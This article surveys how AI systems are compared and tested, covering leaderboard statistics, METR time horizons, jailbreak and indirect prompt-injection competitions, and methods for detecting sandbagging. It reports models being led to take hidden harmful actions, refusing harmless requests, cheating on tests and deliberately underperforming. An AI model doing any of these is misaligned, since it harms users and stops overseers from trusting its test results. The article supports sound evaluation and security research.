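Stockfish's developers test changes to the program, a leading open-source chess engine, on computers lent by volunteers. Two nearly identical engines would play many similar games from the normal starting position, so each game begins from an opening on a prepared list. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours so that each gets the better side once, and the testers analyse the pair as one result. Both engines get the same clock, typically ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Changes that pass get a second test with about six times as much time, since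 an idea that helps in fast games may not help in slow ones.

Testers of AI systems can copy the paired openings by giving every task to both systems. When a language model judges two answers side by side, testers can also show it each pair twice, in opposite orders, because such judges may favour an answer for its position.

Stockfish's testers decide when to stop a match as the results come in. If they stopped as soon as the p-value dropped below 0.05, each check would add another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks, two equal engines would appear different about 19% of the time. The testers instead use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each result, the test compares how probable all the results so far would be under two rival assumptions.

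Testers comparing agents A and B might test the hypothesis that A wins 50% of the tasks that only one agent solves against the hypothesis that it wins 60%. Each task that only A solves adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, to a running total, and each task that only B solves subtracts 0.223. If the testers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, they stop when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and conclude that A is better. If the total reaches −2.94, they stop and drop the claim that A is better.

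In the example above, A won 20 split tasks and B won 8. The total is 1.86, so the testers would continue. They could stop if the score reached 31–12 in A's favor. On average, this test needs about 130 split tasks if either assumption is true, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test with the same risks.

Stopping a test as soon as one side is far enough ahead has drawbacks. It tends to exaggerate the lead, so engine programmers measure the size of an improvement in a separate match of fixed length. The tasks also have to come in random order, or a run of tasks that suit one agent could end the test too soon. Chess testers can always play more games, but a benchmark of 200 tasks may run out before the total reaches either boundary.

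### Publishing only the best result

None of these calculations is valid if a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million Chatbot Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

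If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Rating the winner again with fresh votes would remove that error. But the developer would still have selected the version that best suits the Arena's voters, and that version may be no better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena data helps a great deal with similar prompts, but not how much any company had used such training to climb the leaderboard. Many of the researchers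 worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclosed that their study began with a complaint about how rarely one of those models appeared.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They had already promised to revise their rules after learning that Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned to please voters, not the one people could download. Private testing continued, and in August 2025 Google tested an image model on the site under the name "nano-banana" before announcing it.

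### Votes for style

Voters also reward presentation. A long answer with headings and bold type can beat a plainer one that is just as correct. In 2024 the Arena began to estimate this effect by adding a term to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + s)/400))

Here s is the number of rating points that A gains from differences in length and formatting. If A's longer answers add 40 points and A beats B 54.3% of the time, which corresponds to a 30-point lead, then A's adjusted rating is 10 points below B's. In 2025 the Arena made the adjusted ranking its default.

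The adjustment can also go too far. An answer may be longer because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is responding to its content. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings measure slightly different things, and a buyer who sees a large difference between them can conclude that presentation is affecting the votes.

### No single order

A ranking implies that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. This can fail even when every vote is sensible. For example, a third of prompts might ask for code, a third for letters and a third for mathematics. Voters might rank three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on code; B, C, A on letters; and C, A, B on mathematics. A would then beat B on code and mathematics, B would beat C on code and letters, and C would beat A on letters and mathematics. Each model would beat one rival on two-thirds of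 prompts and lose to the other on two-thirds.

If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives models A, B and C the same rating and predicts that every contest is even, which is wrong for every pair. If the site withdraws C and ranks A and B only on their contests with each other, A moves 120 points ahead of B although neither has changed. Removing models can therefore distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without notice, and that it officially listed only 47 as withdrawn.

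*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found, using Arena data up to September 2026, that developers' best models had distinct strengths across 28 categories. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the average scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied, but their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Those 14 results would be more useful than the averages to a programmer choosing between the two models.

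Changing the ranking formula doesn't solve this. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examined TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Elo, average rank and win rate produced nearly identical rankings, and all three rewarded a model more for avoiding failure than for being the only one to do best on some dataset. A specialized model can therefore rank low and still be the right choice for one kind of work.

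Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to measure how much performance is missed by looking only at the best single model. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and calculated what an oracle would score if it always picked the model most likely to answer each question correctly. Averaged across the benchmarks, the best single model on each scored 82.4% and the oracle scored 88.8%. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, the best single model scored 70.5% and the oracle scored 86.4%.

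They were careful about luck in these estimates. If 21 equally good models answer a question ten times each, one will usually have the best record by chance, just as one of Meta's 27 versions would have the highest rating. If s is the typical spread of a single result, this inflates the oracle's score by about

s × √(2 ln L/G)

where L is the number of models and G the number of runs. For 21 models and ten runs, that is nearly 0.8 of s. This simple version assumes that the models are equally good, so Fowler and colleagues used statistical models to correct the actual results. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the correction lowered the oracle's score from 53.6% to 49.1%.

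The paper's headline figures are less impressive than they sound. Its 54% error reduction for the oracle is the average of the reductions on the separate benchmarks. An improvement from 95.1% to 99.3% on an easy coding test counts as an 86% reduction, while one from 40.8% to 49.0% on a hard agent benchmark counts as only 14%. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

The subtitle's claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance rests on a more generous set-up, in which all 21 models get ten tries at each question and a perfect judge picks out a correct answer if there is one. The average score rises to 95.2%, but the average cost per question goes from about 17 cents to $9.34, not counting the judge. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops software for choosing between models. A real selector has to guess from the question which model will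 do best, so it would fall short of the perfect judge. Still, the results show that several models together can do more than the top-ranked one alone.

### Fitting a curve to find the limit

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show where any system's envelope ends. For that, testers need success rates at several levels of difficulty and a curve through them. METR measures difficulty by t, the time a skilled person needs for the task, and fits

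P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability formula at the start, with log h as the system's ability and log t as the difficulty of the task. Another way to write it is

P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^β

At t = h the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

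h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two points imply a β of about 0.58. The curve predicts success on 91% of five-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs a 90% success rate could rely on the agent only for tasks of up to about seven minutes.

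The required success rate can change which system comes first. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes was far shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer because its fitted curve was steeper. This reversal may not be real. METR (2026) analyzed its own methods and found that using the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each. With a common slope, the model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer 80% horizon.

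A horizon summarizes results across a mixture of tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work without supervision, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

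### How uncertain the horizon is

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between about 3 and 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. In a post about the method's limitations, METR (2026) warned that many readers overstate its precision.

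The choice of curve also affects the estimates. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should take a minute. Under the standard curve, such a failure is almost impossible for a capable agent, so fitting it requires a flatter curve, which also falls more slowly among the long tasks. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% estimate for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimate by a factor of 2.

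METR also found an error in its own software, a penalty for steep slopes that made every curve too flat and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, after publishing the figures above for Opus 4.5.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured limit. When METR left out the tasks whose text was public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks in which the agent had to improve a program's performance. METR considers the high scores on these tasks genuine because Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them and the model did well on similar tasks elsewhere.

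The task lengths are also rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that four-fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which raises the best models' horizons.

### Too few hard tasks

A tester can't locate the point where an agent fails half the time if the agent hardly ever fails. Testers had this problem with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and none was longer than 30 hours.

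If an agent tries each of the five longest tasks once and solves them all, its true success rate on such tasks is probably above 55%, because an agent with that rate would solve all five only 5% of the time. The tester can't tell from these results whether success would drop to 50% at 20 hours or at 200. Any estimate for tasks longer than the longest one tested comes from the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

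Adding more short tasks, which the agent usually completes, would hardly improve the estimate of h. For a given slope, the information that one run gives about h is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the agent's probability of success. This product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and 0.0475 when the agent succeeds 95% of the time, so a run of the easier task gives about a fifth as much information. Testers still need some easier tasks to measure the slope.

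AISI's narrower cyber tasks were also too short for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

It therefore keeps the limit, which makes the models fail often enough to compare them. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is a reasonable way to rank models and follow progress, but finding the most a model can do takes a larger budget and harder tasks.

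METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, but that figure is third-hand. Longer tasks also don't fix every problem with time horizons, since cheating had already made the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

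The new tests also include work that a program can't easily grade. Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can finish a week of programming may therefore reach its limit much sooner on work that depends on judgment. Testers would need a separate curve for that kind of work and would first have to agree on what counts as success.

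## Searching for weaknesses with adversarial probing

Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. The tester chooses each input after seeing how the system handled the last one, so the result is the worst failure the tester could find with a given amount of effort. The methods for comparing scores assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of some kind of work, but attackers have no reason to send a fair sample. They look for one email or web page that makes an agent misbehave, which they can then use repeatedly.

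Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and must never reveal one customer's records to another. One tester sends it 1,000 typical emails and counts the leaks. Another notices that the agent's reply to the fortieth email mentions someone else's order, and writes the next twenty emails to make it reveal more. The first test estimates how often the agent will leak in ordinary use. The second shows whether someone can make it leak, and how much work that takes.

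*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares random and expert-guided searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks, and the expert-guided search found 231 with half as many attacks. On Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 and 385. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

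These counts depend on the attacker as well as the model, and a weak attacker makes every system look safe. The benchmark *GreyZone* (2026) therefore uses 46 attack scenarios in ten applications to compare automated attack services rather than the systems they attack. Testers can check an attacker by trying it on a system with a known weakness, as they would with an elicitation team.

### Rules for a comparable attack

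Testers need to set the same five rules for every system: what counts as a failure, what the attackers know and can change, how much they may spend, who judges the outcome, and when they stop. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that set most of these in advance. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. Participants attacked 13 models by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, a file or a web page.

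In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and its reply to the user gave no sign of this. The attackers controlled one passage in one document, could see the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know so much, but they can often follow up after the agent replies, which the competition didn't allow.

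In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply. A judge that reads only the reply can miss an action the agent doesn't mention, or count one the agent only claims to have taken. Two case studies in *GreyZone* also support checking more than individual replies.

The competition had looser budgets, letting participants switch between models as they liked. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan hid the models' names and presented them to each person in a different order to stop participants from favouring a target. Most models faced 130 to 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of participants and how often a model failed.

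The stopping rule alone can change a result. Suppose an attack works on 10% of tries. Testers who make 100 tries in each of many scenarios will measure about 10%. Testers who stop each scenario at the first success, and then average the scenarios' success rates, will get about 26%, because a success on the first try counts as 100%. They should report the number of tries before the first success instead.

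### When the rates differ but the safety doesn't

An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the defined failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and do so accurately.

A published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model, did not meet the first condition. The method that scored 89% generated 392 answers to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the method that scored 31% generated one. A request that succeeds on 1% of single tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the methods could have had very different scores even if their individual answers were equally likely to be harmful.

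Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain requests with no attack method. They drew 50 answers to each request, under settings that made the answers vary a lot, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, and 31% for plain requests with one answer each. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't exact, but most of the apparent benefit of the best method could have come from trying many times.

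The second condition fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If α is the true success rate, T the share of real successes the judge recognises and F the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = Tα + F(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on systems A and B both succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. For A, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks (T) and 16% of failed ones (F) as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For B, T is 90% and F is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks much less safe, though the only difference is in the judge's errors.

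Testers can correct for this by having experts grade a sample of each system's answers to estimate T and F. Rearranging the formula gives

α = (measured rate − F)/(T − F)

which returns 50% for both systems. The correction is less dependable when real successes are rare. If attacks truly succeed 0.5% of the time, T is 90% and F is only 1%, about two-thirds of the successes the judge counts will be false. For a robust system, experts should therefore check every reported success.

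The requests can also be a poor measure of safety. The study of 17 attack methods reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

This matters a great deal to a buyer comparing developers' safety documents, but not to a tester who only wants to know whether a weakness exists, since one confirmed failure is enough. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's 2026 document for Claude Opus 4.8 reported prompt-injection results from a public benchmark, an automated attacker and 129 browser environments, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to other applications. A buyer can't tell from those figures which model is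 harder to attack.

### What cipher competitions teach

Cryptographers have long tested designs against determined attackers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. Security testers still assume that attackers know the design, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by experiment.

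Testers can probe an AI system more thoroughly if they are told its hidden instructions and how its filters work. A defence may block every attack on an existing list only because none of them was designed to beat it. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to their target easily got past defences whose reported attack success rates were 0%. For the same reason, Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed sets of attacks give a false sense of security.

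In 1997 NIST opened a competition for a new encryption standard. It accepted fifteen designs, published them in full and invited anyone to attack them. Rival entrants were especially useful because they had both the skill and the incentive to find flaws. At the competition's first conference, in 1998, a group that included designers of two rival ciphers, Serpent and Twofish, presented an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta.

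Nobody broke the eventual winner, Rijndael, but an attack on a weakened version gave the judges a rough idea of its safety margin. Rijndael scrambles data in ten rounds with its shortest key, and members of the Twofish team and others found a theoretical attack on a seven-round version.

Partial successes can provide similar information about AI systems. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers got Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to take the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts. Between a quarter and a half of those actions also passed the check on the reply, so the models' main protection was that they rarely took the action. A monitor that checked only their replies would have missed many of the successful attacks.

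The comparison with ciphers has limits. A cryptographer can prove that an attack recovers a key faster than trying every key, but people may disagree about whether an AI system's answer is harmful. Cryptographers also publish their attacks, while Gray Swan kept most of its successful attack texts private, which protects users but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

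In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both tested through programming interfaces rather than finished products, and each relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of a joint exercise with OpenAI. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent built on Claude invented users and situations from 250 written ideas and adapted each conversation to the model's replies. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations without seeing which model it was grading, unless the model named itself.

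GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Claude on most of the tests, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. A system that refused everything would block every attack, so attack success rates should be reported together with the rate of refusing harmless requests.

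For one of its main tests, OpenAI (2025) instead took conversations in which human testers had led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and replayed them word for word to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks better than o3. OpenAI expected this because the testers had aimed the attacks at its own models and hadn't searched for weaknesses specific to Claude. On jailbreaks, the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini, but they matched o3 in one scenario after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

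Both companies said they weren't attempting a precise comparison, and their test settings wouldn't have allowed one. Anthropic turned off extended thinking in its own models when comparing them with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI mostly left Claude's reasoning on, though Claude did better without it in one jailbreak test. Anthropic also couldn't test o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model's interface.

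The exercise revealed weaknesses in widely used models. It would be more like the cipher competition if each company searched for new attacks on both companies' models with the same budget, then tried every successful attack on all the models.

### Two public competitions

A public competition can bring in far more attackers than a developer employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. Across 44 scenarios, they tried to make an agent leak private data, pursue a forbidden aim, produce banned content or take a banned action. The prizes totalled $171,800 and rewarded speed and first successes as well as the number of successes. Automated judges made the first decision, and experts from the British and American AI institutes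 heard appeals.

The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once in every kind of scenario it faced. Average success rates were 5.7% when attackers spoke to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read. The overall average was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The difference could be because Zou and colleagues define their rate per user session, and a session may contain several attempts. The rate for o3 may be too high because it was added late.

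They then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20 to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts in the 2026 competition described earlier. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't prove that agents had become safer since 2025, because the 2026 rate counts single attempts and most scenarios required the attacker to conceal the damage. A model with a low rate per attempt can also still have many weak points. Attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

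In the 2026 results, the success of replayed attacks depended heavily on which model they came from. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5, so a tester who replayed only those would have wrongly concluded that Opus was immune.

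The ranking also changed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to attack in the live competition, but 45% of the replayed attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. A replay shows how well models resist known attacks, while a live search also shows how easily people can find new ones.

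### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 tests, including one for indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on that test. Attacks compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 tries. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

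Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but calls the Gemini figures attack success rates without mentioning the 15 tries. This could mislead readers who compare the Gemini figures with the per-attempt rates from the 2026 competition. If the tries were independent and equally strong, 2.3% within 15 tries would mean about 0.16% per try, and 94.3% would mean about 17%. The conversion is rough because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tries as 15 different attacks, and some were probably stronger than others.

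Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones on prompt injection. Their developers may have put less work into defending against it, but access to earlier attacks may also have mattered. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Developers who trained on those attacks would have had an advantage if the Tracker uses similar ones.

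Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to companies it rates. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's customers, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Those ties don't show that the results are biased, and Google's models came first on prompt injection. But the ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

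### Failures too rare to see

Just as 60 failed runs suggest a success rate below 5%, a test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. If an agent fails with probability p on each random, independent probe, the chance of seeing no failures in n probes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a limit of about

p = 3/n

If probing finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of probes. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 probes with no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 probes with no failures.

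A 1% failure rate is serious if attackers can keep trying. Using the same formula as for repeated attempts at a task, they would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. An agent could therefore pass a test of 300 probes and still be more likely than not to fail against an attacker who tries 100 times.

The rule also applies to FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks means that up to about 0.3% of such attacks might work. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak on these models above $14,200, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if FAR.AI spent $14,200 on the unsuccessful search, the average cost could be as low as $4,700, because a search with that average would still find nothing after $14,200 about 5% of the time. Even then, jailbreaking the best models would cost about 80 times as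 much as jailbreaking the worst.

Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others and, as with pass@k, extra attempts help little on the hardest. Testers should measure success at several numbers of attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

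The rule of three doesn't apply to attackers who learn as they go, because their probes aren't a random sample and their 301st attempt may be much better than their first. Three hundred failed probes by a skilled team are good evidence about that team's methods, but they don't show that another team's success rate would be below 1%.

Ordinary users can also cause rare failures by sending a very large number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict these failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a particular harmful output. If that output is a specific piece of text, testers can calculate even a tiny chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for the model to produce the text.

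Most queries have a negligible chance of causing harm, so the forecast depends on the few with the highest. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. If Pₙ is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, the method of Jones and colleagues amounts to fitting

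−ln Pₙ = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the highest values in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and k is 0.155. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about one in 16,000. Among 100,000 queries it would be one in 870, and among a million about one in 110. A developer who saw no harmful output in the test would have reason to expect some after release.

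Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. If users' habits change, or attackers start building on queries that nearly worked, the riskiest queries will appear sooner than predicted.

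## When a system holds back or cheats on the test

A score can be misleading because the tester used a poor harness, a small budget or an unrepresentative set of tasks. The system's own behaviour can also distort it. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, on purpose or because of training, and it makes a system look less capable than it is. Cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking, means earning credit without doing the task as set, and it makes a system look more capable. If only one of two systems does either, the less capable one can win a head-to-head test.

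### Scoring worse than a guesser

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient could gain from seeming ill, for example by claiming memory loss to win compensation after an accident. One tool is symptom validity testing. An examiner might show the patient a set of pictures, then show each one beside a new picture and ask which of the two the patient saw before. A patient who remembers nothing has to guess and will be right about half the time, so one who scores far below half has probably recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them.

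The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test for a language model. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get 25 right on average. The chance that it gets 15 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 15

or about 1.1%. A score of 15 therefore suggests hidden knowledge, while a score of 25 is just what ignorance would produce. If testers check 100 models that are all guessing, though, they should expect about one score this low, so they need a stricter limit when they run many tests.

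A sandbagging model can easily stay above the limit. Suppose it knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses the other 20, which gives it about 85 when it tries. To bring its average down to 15, it would have to answer 70 of those 80 wrongly. If it deliberately missed only 40, it would score about 45 and look like an honest, mediocre model.

Guessing also isn't always random. If A is the right answer to only 12 of the 100 questions, a model that always answers A scores 12. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the limit at the share of the rarest letter in the answer key, because a model whose choice of letter is unrelated to the right answer can't have an expected score below that.

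### Small models and large ones

In April 2026, Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* tried the clinical method on three small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3.5 mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to do badly. They gave the same answers as before to 61 to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's answers changed much more, but it didn't avoid the right ones. It chose E or F 58% of the time, whatever the question. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points after the instruction.

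Cacioli also asked the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen then scored as low as 2.4%, and Phi as low as 3%. These two could recognise right answers and avoid them, but didn't when given the vaguer instruction to underperform. Checking only for scores below chance would have missed Llama's sandbagging, but counting its answer letters would have exposed it. Below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, according to Cacioli, so clinicians combine several tests.

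Some larger models fall below chance when told to underperform. In a November 2026 paper, Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a stated percentage of their ability. Both normally scored about 97%. Asked for 60%, Claude still scored 98% and Gemini 92%. Asked for 40%, they dropped to 22% and 13%, and at still lower requests both fell to 1.2%. Always answering D would have scored about 24%, so both models must have used the right answers to avoid them. But when a frontier model was told to answer as a beginner, it scored 32% with no obvious pattern in its errors, so a test that looks for below-chance scores would have missed it.

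Gan and colleagues also lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score by training it to copy the answers of a smaller model in the same family. They then varied the strength of the change. At the strongest setting, 97% of the model's new wrong answers were D. In two Llama models, the errors were concentrated on A instead. At a milder setting, the altered Qwen model matched the smaller model's overall accuracy but solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

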